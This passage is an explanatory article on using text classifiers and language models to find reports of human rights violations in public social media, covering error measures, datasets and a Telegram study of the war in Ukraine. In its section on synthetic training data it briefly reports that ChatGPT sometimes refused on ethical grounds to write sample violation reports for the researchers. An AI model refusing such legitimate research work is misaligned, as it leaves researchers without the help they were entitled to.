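# Automated human rights monitoring from public social media: how machine classification works, what it has achieved and what can go wrong

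## What does it mean to monitor human rights violations with a text classifier?

Automated human rights monitoring from public social media uses software to search large streams of public posts for the few in which someone reports a killing, an act of torture, an attack on civilians or another serious abuse. Its main tool is a text classifier, a program that assigns a piece of text to a category, here usually "reports a violation" or "does not". The classifier produces a list of leads, which are unchecked reports that an investigator may follow up.

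*Human Rights Monitoring*, Marit Mæhlum's manual chapter for field officers, divides monitoring into gathering information, verifying it and using it, for instance in a campaign or a court case. Some monitors study laws and policies. Others do events-based monitoring, the Asia Pacific Forum manual's term for collecting and corroborating evidence from victims and witnesses about specific incidents, often to win redress for the people harmed. Text classifiers are mostly used for events-based monitoring.

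### From field visits to public posts

The established method is for an investigator to visit the country, interview victims and local groups for a week or two, and present a report some months later. Alhelbawy, Lattimer and colleagues (2020) note in *An NLP-Powered Human Rights Monitoring Platform* that in many wars investigators can no longer get in, or can do so only at great risk. Mosul, in Iraq, was too dangerous for interviewers while Islamic State held the city. But people in such places have phones, and some post about what happened to them even though they would never approach a human rights organisation, perhaps because they don't know it, don't trust it or doubt that it can change anything.

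People post far more on social media than human monitors can read. Alhelbawy, Lattimer and colleagues cite an estimate of 27.4 million tweets a day from the Arab world in March 2017. At five seconds per tweet, one day's tweets would take about 38,000 hours to read. Hiring more readers helps only up to a point, because the work is distressing and requires language skills and local knowledge. Aronson (2018) described the same limits for conflict video, which researchers already could not keep up with. Official investigators now work at a similar scale. The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which collects evidence for prosecutions, has collected and processed more than 28 million items, according to JusticeInfo's *Myanmar escalating aerial attacks on civilians*. The Mechanism's own *Myanmar Mechanism investigations reveal deliberate attacks on civilians by the Myanmar military*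 (2026) lists social media posts among its material, alongside more than 750 witness accounts.

An early attempt to collect reports from the public began in Kenya. Violence followed the disputed election of December 2007, and the government banned live media coverage. *Kenya cyberactivism in the aftermath of political violence* (Global Voices, 2008) reported that many people worried the press was undercounting the dead and injured. The blogger Ory Okolloh, in *Ushahidi, or 'testimony'*, recalls asking readers to send in incidents and quickly being overwhelmed by the replies. On 3 January 2008 Okolloh proposed a website to map such reports. Volunteers had it running in less than a week and named it Ushahidi, Swahili for "testimony". People could report by text message or through the site, anonymously if they wished, and staff checked every report before publishing it. They phoned or emailed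 the sender where they could, compared anonymous reports with other sources, and published credible ones they couldn't confirm with a note saying so. When someone reported violence in the town of Garissa, several others wrote within hours that there was none.

Ushahidi became free software that other groups used for elections and disasters, but it depended on people submitting reports to it. A version for the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, launched in November 2008, drew far fewer reports than Okolloh expected. People who were fleeing had no time to file them, some could not charge their phones, and many feared reprisals. Searching what people have already posted avoids part of this problem, since nobody has to learn that a reporting site exists.

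In *Human Rights Event Detection from Heterogeneous Social Media Graphs* (2015), Chen and Neill searched for human rights events in 96 million tweets, a tenth of all those from Mexico over two years. They kept only tweets containing a word such as "torture" or "kidnapping", then used a program to look for clusters of users, places, terms and links that were unusually active on the same days. Of the 50 strongest clusters, 39 concerned human rights events. One formed in July 2013 on the day a politician announced on Twitter that a missing colleague, Aquiles González Mayorga, had been found murdered, a day before local news articles reported it. The 11 false alarms included clusters about hunting, the US state of New Mexico and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Chen and Neill suggested that a classifier could learn to screen out such tweets if given enough labelled examples.

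Other researchers were already collecting those examples in Arabic. In *Towards a Corpus of Violence Acts in Arabic Social Media*, Alhelbawy, Poesio and Kruschwitz (2016) published a collection of tweets about violent events, which paid online workers had sorted by type of violence. *Exploiting Social Media to Address Fundamental Human Rights Issues*, by Poesio, Alhelbawy and colleagues, describes training a classifier on these tweets for a reporting portal on Iraq.

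Human rights investigators now also use AI for quite different tasks. Human Rights Watch describes one in *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026). Brazilian officials gave it about 4,400 hours of police body-camera footage from a raid in Rio de Janeiro in which 122 people died, and it trained models to find moments when an officer had covered the lens or left the camera lying still. It documented more than 250 obstructions. That footage was a fixed collection from a known source, whereas public posts keep arriving, mostly from strangers.

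### Violations and reports of violations

Two bodies of law are relevant to what monitors look for, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) compares them in *International Humanitarian Law and International Human Rights Law* (2021). Human rights law governs how governments treat individuals, in peace and in war. Some treaties let a government suspend certain rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but never the bans on torture, slavery and arbitrary killing. International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, applies only during armed conflict. It binds every party, including rebel groups, and protects people who are not fighting or have stopped fighting. Parties must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they may not attack a military target if the harm to civilians would be disproportionate.

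Police who torture a prisoner breach human rights law whether or not there is a war. A rebel group that deliberately shells a market breaches the law of armed conflict. The ICRC says it is unsettled whether the group has also violated human rights, though a growing body of opinion holds that armed groups should respect human rights, particularly where they act like a government. A soldier who shoots an enemy soldier in battle has usually breached neither body of law. People who build classifiers tend to need something simpler, and Alhelbawy, Lattimer and colleagues put crimes against civilians by governments, militias and other organisations into a single category, "human rights abuse".

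Even a simple category can depend on facts that a post does not contain. "Shell hit the bakery, nine dead" leaves open who fired, what they were aiming at and what they knew about the people inside. An investigator can try to find out, but a classifier has only the six words of the post.

For the same reason, a classifier cannot tell an actual violation from a post claiming that one happened. The claim may be accurate, mistaken or invented. If two people post the same sentence, one truthfully and one as propaganda, a program that reads only the text will give both the same result. Such a program could easily have flagged the false message about Garissa. Software can also examine how a message spreads from user to user, and Chen and Neill cite research in which such patterns helped to tell reliable messages from unreliable ones. They still advised asking human rights organisations to investigate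 their clusters rather than assuming that the events had happened.

### One post through the pipeline

Suppose a resident of Darsa, an invented town, posts this: "Soldiers came before dawn and took my cousin and four other men from our street. Nobody will say where they are."

A monitoring group's software first has to collect the post, typically by requesting new posts in a certain language or from a certain area. The post is hard to locate because its writer did not name the town. Chen and Neill looked first for a place name in the text, then for a location tag from the phone, and finally at the home town in the user's profile. The Darsa post has no location tag, so locating it depends on a profile that the writer may have filled in years ago or left blank.

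A keyword filter then discards every post that lacks a word from a chosen list. This takes little computation and greatly shrinks the stream, but it is imprecise. Chen and Neill's examples from their list are torture, murder, rape, disappearance, killing, massacre, beating and kidnapping, along with the Spanish equivalents. The Darsa post contains none of them, so a filter with only those words would discard a plain account of what may be an enforced disappearance, and nobody would know. Adding "soldiers" and "took" would keep the post but also let in many others about parades, films and football.

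The classifier then gives each remaining post a score, often between 0 and 1, and flags those above a cut-off the group has chosen. If the Darsa post scores 0.91, that number measures how strongly its wording matches what the program treats as a report of a violation, not the probability that soldiers came to Darsa. The hard cases are posts that resemble reports of violations. Poesio and colleagues give the examples of four people injured in a brawl and at least 24 dead when a migrant boat sank. Both involve real suffering, but they labelled neither as a human rights violation.

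An analyst reads the flagged posts along with the date, the replies and the account's earlier posts, which the classifier did not consider. The analyst discards song lyrics and posts about anniversaries of old massacres, keeps the Darsa post as a lead, and groups together posts about the same incident, since many people may write about one event.

Somebody then has to verify it. HURIDOCS's *Introduction to Documentation* (2026), a training text for people who document abuses, defines verification as establishing whether information is correct and consistent by comparing different sources. For Darsa this could mean looking for other posts from the same street, asking a local lawyer which people are in detention, and interviewing the family if contact would not endanger them. Investigators who want their findings to stand up in court can follow the Berkeley Protocol, international standards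 for investigations using open-source information, which is material that anyone can lawfully see or obtain, such as public posts.

HURIDOCS describes a record as data about one person, event or other thing, entered in a set of fields. The Darsa record would give the date, the place, the number of men taken, the alleged perpetrators, the sources and the verification status. If nobody has confirmed the event, the record should show that, as Ushahidi's staff did by marking the reports they could not confirm.

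### Counting the errors

No classifier gets every post right, and researchers use several measures to describe its errors. If 20 out of 1,000 posts actually report violations, the base rate, or share of relevant posts, is 2%. A classifier might flag 40 of the 1,000 posts and be right about 16 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of violations | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Other posts | 24 | 956 | 980 |
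| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are relevant, here 16 out of 40, or 40%. Recall is the share of all relevant posts that the classifier flagged, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Low precision wastes analysts' time. Low recall is harder to notice because analysts never see the posts the classifier missed. Recall measured this way also leaves out any relevant posts that the keyword filter had already removed.

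Plain accuracy, the share of all posts sorted correctly, is nearly useless here. This classifier sorts 972 posts correctly, or 97.2%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98%.

Researchers often fold precision (P) and recall (R) into one number. The F1 score weighs them equally:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2 ≈ 0.53

The result sits below the ordinary average of 0.6 because the formula pulls towards the weaker of the two figures. This stops a lopsided program from looking good: one that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall and 2% precision, and its F1 would be about 0.04. The F2 score favours recall:

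F2 = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R) = 5 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 2.4 ≈ 0.67

The right score to use depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A group that fears missing a massacre, and has people to sift through false alarms, will care more about F2. Alhelbawy, Lattimer and colleagues chose to aim for high precision instead. A group can partly control this balance through the cut-off, since raising it usually increases precision and lowers recall.

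The base rate matters just as much, and nobody can adjust it. On 10,000 posts that contain the same 20 reports, the same classifier would still find 16. But if it wrongly flags other posts at the same rate as before, it also raises about 244 false alarms, and its precision falls from 40% to about 6%.

### Training and prompting

There are two main ways to get a classifier. In the older one, people label several thousand posts by hand as reports of violations or not, which is known as annotation. A program then predicts a label for each post, compares it with the human label and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. Developers hold back some of the labelled posts to test the classifier after training.

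The newer method uses a large language model, a general-purpose text model already trained on a very large amount of writing. The user gives it a written instruction, or prompt, such as "Answer yes or no: does the writer of this post state that soldiers, police or an armed group harmed civilians?", followed by the post. Some users add a few worked examples. A group can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send sensitive posts to an outside company. With prompting, the group doesn't need thousands of labelled posts for training, but it still needs people to label some posts so that it can measure the model's precision and recall.

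## Which violations can be found in text?

Before training a classifier or writing a prompt, a group has to decide what to look for. Some researchers look for event reports, which are posts saying that a killing, a shelling or an arrest took place. Others look for harmful speech, where the post itself is the suspected abuse, such as a call to attack a minority or a threat against a woman politician.

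Two more invented posts from Darsa call for different kinds of investigation. "They shot the baker at the checkpoint" is an event report, and an investigator has to find out whether anyone shot the baker. "People from the eastern quarter are rats, and rats get poisoned" reports no event, but it may help to bring about a killing. For this second post, the investigator already has the words and needs to work out who wrote them, whom the writer meant and how readers were likely to take them. A classifier for event reports should flag the post about the baker and ignore the one about rats.

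Hostile posts also differ legally from acts such as soldiers shooting a civilian at a checkpoint. The shooting may be a violation in the strict sense, but hostile posts seldom are, because most come from private people. Still, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges governments to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

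### Event reports

People who care about human rights often write about them in general terms, which makes reports of actual violations hard to pick out. Pilankar, Haque and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Violation of Human Rights via Social Media*, tried to separate such reports from general comment in English tweets. They gathered 15,590 tweets from organisations such as Human Rights Watch and Amnesty, from activists including Malala Yousafzai and Nadia Murad, and from searches for phrases like "attack on civilians". One annotator labelled 10,077 of them, looking for a stated incident and, as further clues, a victim and an assailant. Only 1,057 qualified. Some of the others came close, such as one that condemned violence against peacefully protesting students and urged the authorities to respect dissent, but did not say that anyone had been hurt.

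A second annotator relabelled 200 of the tweets and almost always agreed with the first. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.90 out of 1.

Pilankar and colleagues trained three classifiers and tested them on 2,520 tweets, of which 264 reported violations. Two of the classifiers, which used weighted word counts, reached 93% accuracy, but a program that never flagged anything would have reached almost 90%. One of the two found 103 of the 264 reports and the other found 108, a recall of about 40%. Judging by its overall accuracy, the classifier that found 103 raised at most 28 false alarms, so its main fault was missing reports. The third classifier, based on the neural language model BERT, reached only 75% accuracy. Pilankar and colleagues suspected that the near-miss opinion tweets and the shortage of positive examples were to blame. Many of the tweets also came from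 organisations and activists who write about abuses professionally, so it is hard to know how well the classifiers would handle a frightened resident's spelling and slang.

After finding a report, a monitoring group needs to extract details for its records. *A New Task and Dataset on Detecting Attacks on Human Rights Defenders* (Ran, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces HRDsAttack, a collection of 500 English news articles for training programs to do this. Ran and colleagues chose news over social media because articles are longer, easier to obtain and generally more trustworthy. For each article, paid online workers recorded 13 details of the main attack, covering the perpetrator, the type of violation, the victims, the place and the date. The victim details include name, age group, sex and whether the person was a journalist, a trade unionist or another kind of human rights defender.

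The types of violation come from UN guidance: killing, torture, kidnapping, arbitrary detention, enforced disappearance and "other". Some differ in who was responsible. Taking someone by force is kidnapping if the state neither carried it out nor authorised it. It is enforced disappearance if the state was behind it and then denies it or hides the victim's whereabouts. The earlier Darsa post, about soldiers who took five men from a street, could be either, depending on whose soldiers they were.

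Ran and colleagues trained T5, a language model that can answer questions about a text, on 300 of the articles and tested it on 100. It was very good at recognising whether an article mentioned a perpetrator (F1 of 0.97) and fairly good at naming the type of violation (0.71). It did much worse on the facts an investigator would need to find the event. It gave the right country for 66% of the articles, the right city for 23% and the right day for 14%, and its F1 for victims' names was 0.47. It gave the right region for only 3%, partly because the workers had filled in that field inconsistently, with some entering London as a region. T5 is small by current standards, and newer models would probably do better on names and dates. But a post is much shorter than a news article, and its writer often leaves out the place and date because friends and neighbours already know them.

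### Harmful speech

Dehumanising language presents people as less than human, for instance as vermin. *Dehumanisation in Russian and Ukrainian Telegram in 2022* (Chernenko, 2025) examined how it changed when Russia invaded Ukraine. The study covered more than 830,000 posts from 185 leading news and political channels (90 Russian, 95 Ukrainian) on the messaging service Telegram between 24 December 2021 and 24 April 2022. Chernenko first kept the posts that mentioned the other side, using a list of labels such as the names of cities and politicians. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, was then to classify each post twice, with a prompt refined on 225 hand-labelled posts.

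That classification was unfinished when the paper came out, so the paper's percentages come from a simpler method, a dictionary of derogatory terms. In the Russian channels, the share of posts about the other side that contained such a term rose from 5.3% before the invasion to 14.6% afterwards. In the Ukrainian channels, it rose from 5.6% to 12.2%. Chernenko's preliminary reading was that the Russian posts came mainly from state-affiliated channels and the Ukrainian ones from bloggers and local media. If that holds up, it matters legally, because a state is easier to hold responsible for what its own media publish than for what a blogger writes.

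But dictionary counts are rough. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (2024) tests a simple method, based on keywords and emotional tone, on passages of the kind found in film subtitles and web forums. The method had a recall of 0.75 but a precision of only 0.24, so about three in four of the passages it flagged were not dehumanising. Chernenko's paper gives no precision for its dictionary. If it is similarly low, the true shares would be far smaller than those reported. Dictionary errors are less likely to explain the rise, since the same dictionary produced the figures before and after the invasion, although people may also quote and discuss insults more often in wartime. Chernenko's follow-up, *Networked Hatred*, used language models to classify 238,190 posts, but the full statistical analysis was still pending.

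Sometimes hundreds of posts together cause harm even though no single one does much. OPORA, a Ukrainian civic organisation, looked for this in 91,245 messages posted between 19 November 2024 and 7 April 2025 on 25 of the country's most popular Telegram channels. It used keywords and a language model to find mentions of five groups: people with disabilities, veterans and military families, people displaced within Ukraine, Ukrainians abroad and Russian-speakers. Analysts then read these posts to see how the channels portrayed each group.

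The channels mostly mentioned disability in connection with military service, often in stories about men who had bought a false disability status to avoid the draft. Any one of these stories may be accurate, but OPORA argues that together they make readers suspicious of anyone with a disability certificate. A classifier that judges posts one at a time cannot detect this combined effect, and OPORA left that judgement to its analysts.

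Even sorting messages by group gave uneven results. OPORA reports an average accuracy of 89%, but that average comes almost entirely from 2,390 messages filed under "other". For the five groups, the software was right on 62 of 80 messages, and on only 2 of 6 for Russian-speakers. Analysts also discarded more than 200 of the 423 Russian-language posts that the software had retrieved about disability.

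In a later study, OPORA had language models look for violent rhetoric directly in 67 channels from July to September 2025, and they flagged about 4.3% of messages. The definition covered calls for violence and dehumanising language, but also content that undermines trust in the state in ways that might legitimise aggression. The material OPORA describes includes posts calling the president's office a circus. OPORA says it accepts criticism of politicians as normal and necessary, but a government could easily use such a broad definition against its critics. The analysts also found many posts that presented street fights, beatings and rapes as entertainment, some with laughing emojis. Such a post reports an event, and if OPORA is right that it makes readers indifferent to violence, it is also harmful speech.

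Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *ALTO*. They studied technology-facilitated gender-based violence, which includes online threats, sexual harassment, degrading insults and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Partner organisations in Jordan, Kenya and French-speaking West Africa ran tip lines where people could forward abuse they had seen. The response was uneven, so the team added posts found through keyword searches on X. From about 19,000 items they selected 3,022 for labelling, in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. They chose most of these by active learning, in which software picks out the examples it is least certain about for people to label.

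All the annotators were women from the regions concerned, and they often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a post was about gender at all ranged from 0.40 in Arabic to 0.66 in French, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the broad type of harm it was about 0.5. Pilankar and colleagues' kappa of 0.90 is a different measure, but the gap is large. It is also understandable, because two people can readily agree that a tweet says someone was attacked, while a sneer or a joke leaves much more room for interpretation. Early on, the annotators had to discuss how to label female slurs aimed at men, and they decided that these were gendered but usually not violence against women.

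Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on the 2,117 items whose labels the annotators had largely agreed on or an expert had settled. They compared existing models with new ones trained on ALTO and older datasets. They also tested both sets of models on a benchmark made from the older datasets, where abuse is rarer. All scores below are F1 scores.

| Language | Best existing model, on ALTO | New model, on ALTO | New model, on the benchmark | Share of abuse in the benchmark |
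|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 13.3% |
| African French | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 2.9% |
| Swahili | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 2.1% |

Training helped in every language, but scores fell sharply on the benchmark. This is the base-rate problem again, because about 40% of the ALTO test items were abusive and hardly any real stream comes near that share. The Swahili benchmark figure means very little, since the test contained only three abusive posts.

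Existing models missed between a third and two thirds of "animosity", the category for indirect hostility. A version trained on all three languages together missed no more than 22%, but it also flagged most of the harmless posts that mentioned women or gender (59% in Arabic and 79% in French). One such post contained "go facile", West African slang for a promiscuous woman, which the writer had reclaimed to describe herself. A monitoring group that used such a model to catch veiled abuse would also flag many posts by women about their own lives.

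### Why sudden violence dominates

Classifiers for event reports mostly look for sudden physical violence. Chen and Neill's example keywords were nearly all violent acts, and the prompt in *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) lists killing civilians, destroying civilian property, rape, torture and executions.

A single sentence can fully report a killing, because a killing happens at one time and place and everybody has a word for it. The shelling of a market also has many witnesses, who may all post within the hour. Methods that look for sudden bursts of similar messages depend on this.

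Researchers' sampling adds to the imbalance. Ran and colleagues found few articles about torture or kidnapping in their pilot studies, so they added articles containing the words "torture" or "kidnapping". This gave the program enough examples to learn from, but in the added articles a journalist had already named the violation.

Suppose the hospital in Darsa begins to turn away people from the eastern quarter, and one of them posts: "Third time this month. They say there are no appointments until spring." This reads like any complaint about a waiting list. The discrimination appears only when somebody compares who gets appointments with who doesn't, and no post contains that comparison. Secret detention may leave even less evidence in text, because the prisoner cannot post, the authorities deny holding him, and a frightened family may write only that their son has not called.

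A law can also violate people's rights without any incident for a witness to describe. Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law left the Rohingya, a persecuted minority, effectively stateless. Posts about such a law are mostly opinion. Palakodety, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell (2020), in *Voice for the Voiceless*, built a classifier to find YouTube comments that defend the Rohingya, who were largely absent from the discussion. One of their example comments says that the Rohingya should get citizenship. Under Pilankar and colleagues' rules, an annotator would have to label it as opinion, although it concerns one of the most serious wrongs done to them.

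### Two attempts at slower abuses

Posts about access to health care can test this reasoning. *Reddit After Roe* (Pessianzadeh, Poole and Rezapour, 2026) studies 17,534 posts from 2022 in four Reddit forums about abortion. That year, the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, ending the constitutional right to abortion. If slow or structural harms rarely produce event reports, most of these posts should take some other form.

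About half of the posts were political or moral arguments that described no personal experience of abortion. Of the 3,502 posts written before an abortion, 2,508 asked for information. People trying to get care want to know which clinic is open or whether a parcel of pills will arrive. They have little reason to describe what happened in the way a monitor would want. Some don't use the word "abortion". Pessianzadeh and colleagues cite research on the use of "camping" as a code for it in places with restrictive laws.

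Language models could still sort the obstacles that people described into eight types. The best one, GPT-4o, had an average F1 of 0.75, with 0.92 on legal barriers but only 0.67 on shortages of clinics or staff and 0.58 on medical problems. So a classifier designed to recognise questions and worries can find people struggling to get care, but it cannot determine whether anyone violated their rights. The most common barriers were emotional ones such as fear and guilt, and the categories cover both a quarrel with a partner and a state ban. These forums are also unusual because strangers there give practical answers, so people have a reason to write. A prisoner's family or a patient in Darsa may have nowhere comparable to ask.

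Forced labour is harder still, because workers whose employers control their movements or papers are unlikely to post about it. *Neurosymbolic Feature Extraction for Identifying Forced Labor in Supply Chains* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model to extract warning signs from published articles instead of social media. In *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment*, Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) used 164 online job advertisements that had drawn in victims. Anti-slavery charities working in the UK, Nepal and Bangladesh supplied the advertisements, which their casework had tied to confirmed forced labour. For comparison, the team added 300 advertisements from legitimate employers in similar lines of work.

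With text features alone, the best classifier reached an F1 of 0.86 on held-out advertisements, and adding image features raised it to 0.94. Nearly half of the deceptive advertisements mentioned visas or sponsorship, compared with 4% of the legitimate ones. Some familiar warning signs did not help. Spelling mistakes were about equally common in both groups, and urgent language was more common in the legitimate advertisements.

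More than a third of the advertisements in this collection were deceptive, so precision would almost certainly be much lower on an ordinary job site. The classifier might also flag honest employers who sponsor visas, because its training data included few such employers. The labels are unusually reliable because each deceptive advertisement led to a documented case, whereas Pilankar and colleagues' labels record only what a tweet stated. Assembling the 164 took two years of casework.

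Siraj and colleagues investigated a hidden abuse by reading what recruiters, rather than victims, had published. Recruiters have to advertise publicly, even when the people they exploit cannot safely write about it. This approach would not work for secret detention, because the people responsible have no need to advertise.

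## How is a classifier trained to find reports of violations?

Sudden physical violence is easier to identify from text than other abuses are. In 2023, Poli Nemkova and colleagues set out to find reports of it in Telegram posts about Russia's war in Ukraine. They trained language models from 2018 and 2019, so the models' scores are now out of date. Later researchers have reused the posts to test models that need only a written instruction. But anyone who trains a classifier still has to take much the same steps, as the builders of classifiers for Arabic and Portuguese did.

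### Choosing posts and narrowing the definition

The researchers chose Telegram because so much war news passed through it. About two-thirds of people in Ukraine used it after the invasion, and Russia had blocked Twitter. They collected more than 2.3 million posts in Russian and Ukrainian from 95 public channels that covered politics or the war.

Labelling all 2.3 million posts was impractical, so the researchers drew 30 at random from each channel, and the labelled set came to 3,076 posts. A channel that posts twice a day therefore counts as much as one that posts two hundred times. This makes the sample varied, but the share of violation reports in it may not match the share in the full stream. Most of the channels were news channels, so a classifier trained on their posts learns how an editor describes a shelling, which may not be how a neighbour does.

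The Universal Declaration of Human Rights covers subjects ranging from torture to schooling. The researchers selected six violations of it that they expected to see often in a war: killing civilians, destroying civilian property, rape, torture, execution and mistreating prisoners. They merged rape, torture and execution into one type, which left four, but in the end they labelled each text only by whether it reported a violation.

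A short list gives labellers a question they can answer, but the classifier won't be trained to find violations that aren't on it. Labellers would probably answer "no" for the post from Darsa about soldiers who took five men from a street, because it mentions no killing or ill-treatment. Deportation and censorship are also missing from the list. An analyst who sees no flagged posts about deportation could easily conclude that nobody is writing about it.

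The annotators were asked to mark text that *potentially* mentioned a violation. The researchers' "yes" examples include a sentence about nine civilian victims of shelling, which cites an agency of the Russian-backed separatists in Luhansk, and a report that a missile attack on Zaporizhzhia damaged blocks of flats. Neither establishes that the attacker broke the law. The "no" examples include a Ukrainian military statement about missiles shot down and a complaint that nobody cares about Ukrainian lives. The prompt later written for this task in *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* adds that destroying a military object, such as an airbase, does not count as a violation.

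### Labelling 15,693 sentences

The researchers used software to split the posts into 15,693 sentences, averaging 13 words, and had people label each one separately. They did this because a long post may mention several violations, and they wanted an analyst to receive the whole post with the relevant sentence highlighted.

Annotators could see the whole post while they labelled, but the classifier got one sentence at a time. Suppose a post reads: "They shelled us all night. Two dozen houses are gone." An annotator can mark the second sentence as a report of a violation because of the first. The classifier has to judge the second sentence alone, and that sentence could also describe damage from a forest fire.

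Four native Russian speakers labelled the data, following instructions in Russian. The researchers chose people with differing political views, a sensible precaution when each side in a war accuses the other. One annotator went through every sentence and marked 228 as reports of violations. Two annotators then independently labelled a selection of the posts, and a political expert settled their disagreements. In the end, 273 sentences, or 1.7% of the total, were labelled as reports of violations.

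The two annotators reached only "moderate" agreement, as measured by Cohen's kappa, whose formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills* (Nemkova, Ubani and Albert, 2025) used a later sample of 1,000 posts from the same Telegram data. Two annotators agreed on 816 of them, an observed agreement of 0.816. About half of the posts reported violations, so two people guessing in those proportions would agree about half the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.816 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.63.

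By convention, agreement of 0.41 to 0.60 is called "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify shoulder fractures, uses the same bands but describes them as arbitrary. The two Telegram results may therefore be closer than their labels suggest. Both are well below the 0.90 that Pilankar and colleagues reported for English tweets.

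Kappa matters most when the thing being labelled is rare. If two annotators each mark 20 sentences out of 1,000 but have only 10 in common, they agree on 980 sentences. Chance alone would give about 961, so their kappa is only 0.49, and each has rejected half of what the other marked. When people differ that much over what counts as a report, some of a classifier's apparent errors are posts to which another annotator would have given the same label. Disputed posts seem to be harder for software too. In the 2025 study, GPT-4 with an English prompt and no examples had an F1 of 0.86 on the posts that both annotators had labelled alike and 0.65 on the 184 they had disputed.

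### From labels to a trained model

The researchers set aside 20% of the posts as a test set and trained the classifier on the rest. They split the data by post so that sentences from the same post could not appear in both sets, which would have made the test too easy.

| | Posts | Sentences | Positive sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,466 | 12,554 | 228 |
| Test | 610 | 3,139 | 45 |

The researchers began with a baseline, a simple method used to judge whether training a model is worthwhile. A program extracted 30 keywords, and the baseline flagged any sentence that contained at least one. Some were relevant, such as "torture", "shelling" and "Bucha", the town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians. Others, such as "people", "city", "information" and "video", appear in all kinds of news. A person choosing keywords by hand would have left those out, so this baseline is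 probably weaker than a good keyword filter.

The main candidate was multilingual BERT, a model with about 110 million adjustable numbers arranged in 12 layers. Its developers had already trained it on text in many languages, so it did not have to learn Russian from 12,554 sentences. The researchers only had to adapt it to their task, a process called fine-tuning. The model outputs a probability that a given sentence reports a violation.

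With so few positive examples, a large model can memorise them and then do badly on new text. To limit this, the researchers froze the first six layers, adjusted only the last six and stopped after five passes through the data. They did the same with RuBERT, a version specialised in Russian, and XLM-RoBERTa, trained on web text in 100 languages.

### Making up for rare examples

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, and with so few reports, a model can do well by answering "no" almost every time. In *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance*, Henning, Beluch and colleagues (2022) write that language software commonly has this weakness on rare categories, and that it is difficult to find a good remedy for any particular task. The Telegram researchers tried three remedies.

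The researchers first changed the loss function, the formula that turns each mistake into a number for training to reduce. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives a real report only a 10% chance of being a report, the loss is −ln(0.1), or 2.30. The researchers multiplied the loss on real reports by 0.83 and the loss on all other sentences by 0.17. The loss for that mistake then becomes 1.91, almost five times the 0.39 for an equally bad misjudgement of a sentence that isn't a report. They tried other weights, including equal ones, and kept this pair because it worked best.

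Even though each report counted five times as much as any other sentence, the 228 reports carried only about 8% of the total weight in training, because the 12,326 other sentences outnumbered them by 54 to 1. The researchers therefore needed more reports.

Their second remedy was back-translation, in which software translates a sentence into another language and back again to get a differently worded version. "A shell hit the school and killed three pupils" might return as "Three students died when a projectile struck the school". The researchers sent each of the 228 reports through five chains, each with two languages in the middle:

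- Arabic and Japanese
- Turkish and Farsi
- Chinese and Polish
- Hebrew and German
- Thai and Greek

This added 1,140 reports and raised their share of the training sentences to 10%. With the loss weights included, their share of the total weight rose to about 35%.

Each new sentence is given the same label as the original, which is safe only if the meaning stays the same. If a translation chain turned "executed" into "carried out", the classifier would receive a harmless sentence labelled as a report of a killing. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, add that translation models tend to use common words, so the new versions can be repetitive, and that quality varies with the language.

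Radliński and colleagues also tested how much back-translation helps, using Reddit comments labelled by emotion. On the five rarest emotions, a small model trained on the original data had an average F1 of 0.17. Adding back-translations from DeepL raised this to 0.39, but including five copies of each rare comment instead raised it to 0.31. The Telegram researchers did not try plain copies, so part of their gain may have come from showing the model the same reports more often rather than from varying the wording.

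The third remedy was to have ChatGPT write reports from scratch. The researchers asked for Russian sentences describing violations in the war, and at first ChatGPT described only violations by Russia. After they asked it why, the output became more balanced. A second prompt, to act as a Telegram channel and write ten one-sentence posts, produced more suitable examples. ChatGPT sometimes refused the same prompt on ethical grounds and sometimes responded in a quite different style. The researchers discarded five irrelevant sentences, which left 510.

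The one-sided first batch of ChatGPT sentences could have biased the classifier. If every report in the training data names Russian soldiers, a model can learn that the word "Russian" signals a violation. It would then flag harmless news about Russian troops and miss abuses by Ukrainian troops, and its users might take the resulting list as evidence about which side commits more abuses. Balancing the ChatGPT sentences doesn't rule out this bias, because the real sentences may be lopsided too. The study's scores combine all the alleged perpetrators, so they don't show whether the classifier is biased.

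Timoneda (2025), in *The Synthetic Imputation Approach*, proposes a way to keep the invented texts closer to real ones. For each new text, GPT-4o receives a new set of five real examples and is told to keep their common ideas but change the sentence structure and details. This should make the style more realistic, although any slant in the real examples would probably carry over to the invented texts.

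### What the scores showed

The researchers cared most about not missing reports, so they used F2 as their main score. These are the results for the keywords and for multilingual BERT on the 3,139 test sentences.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| BERT, original data | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| BERT, with ChatGPT sentences | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
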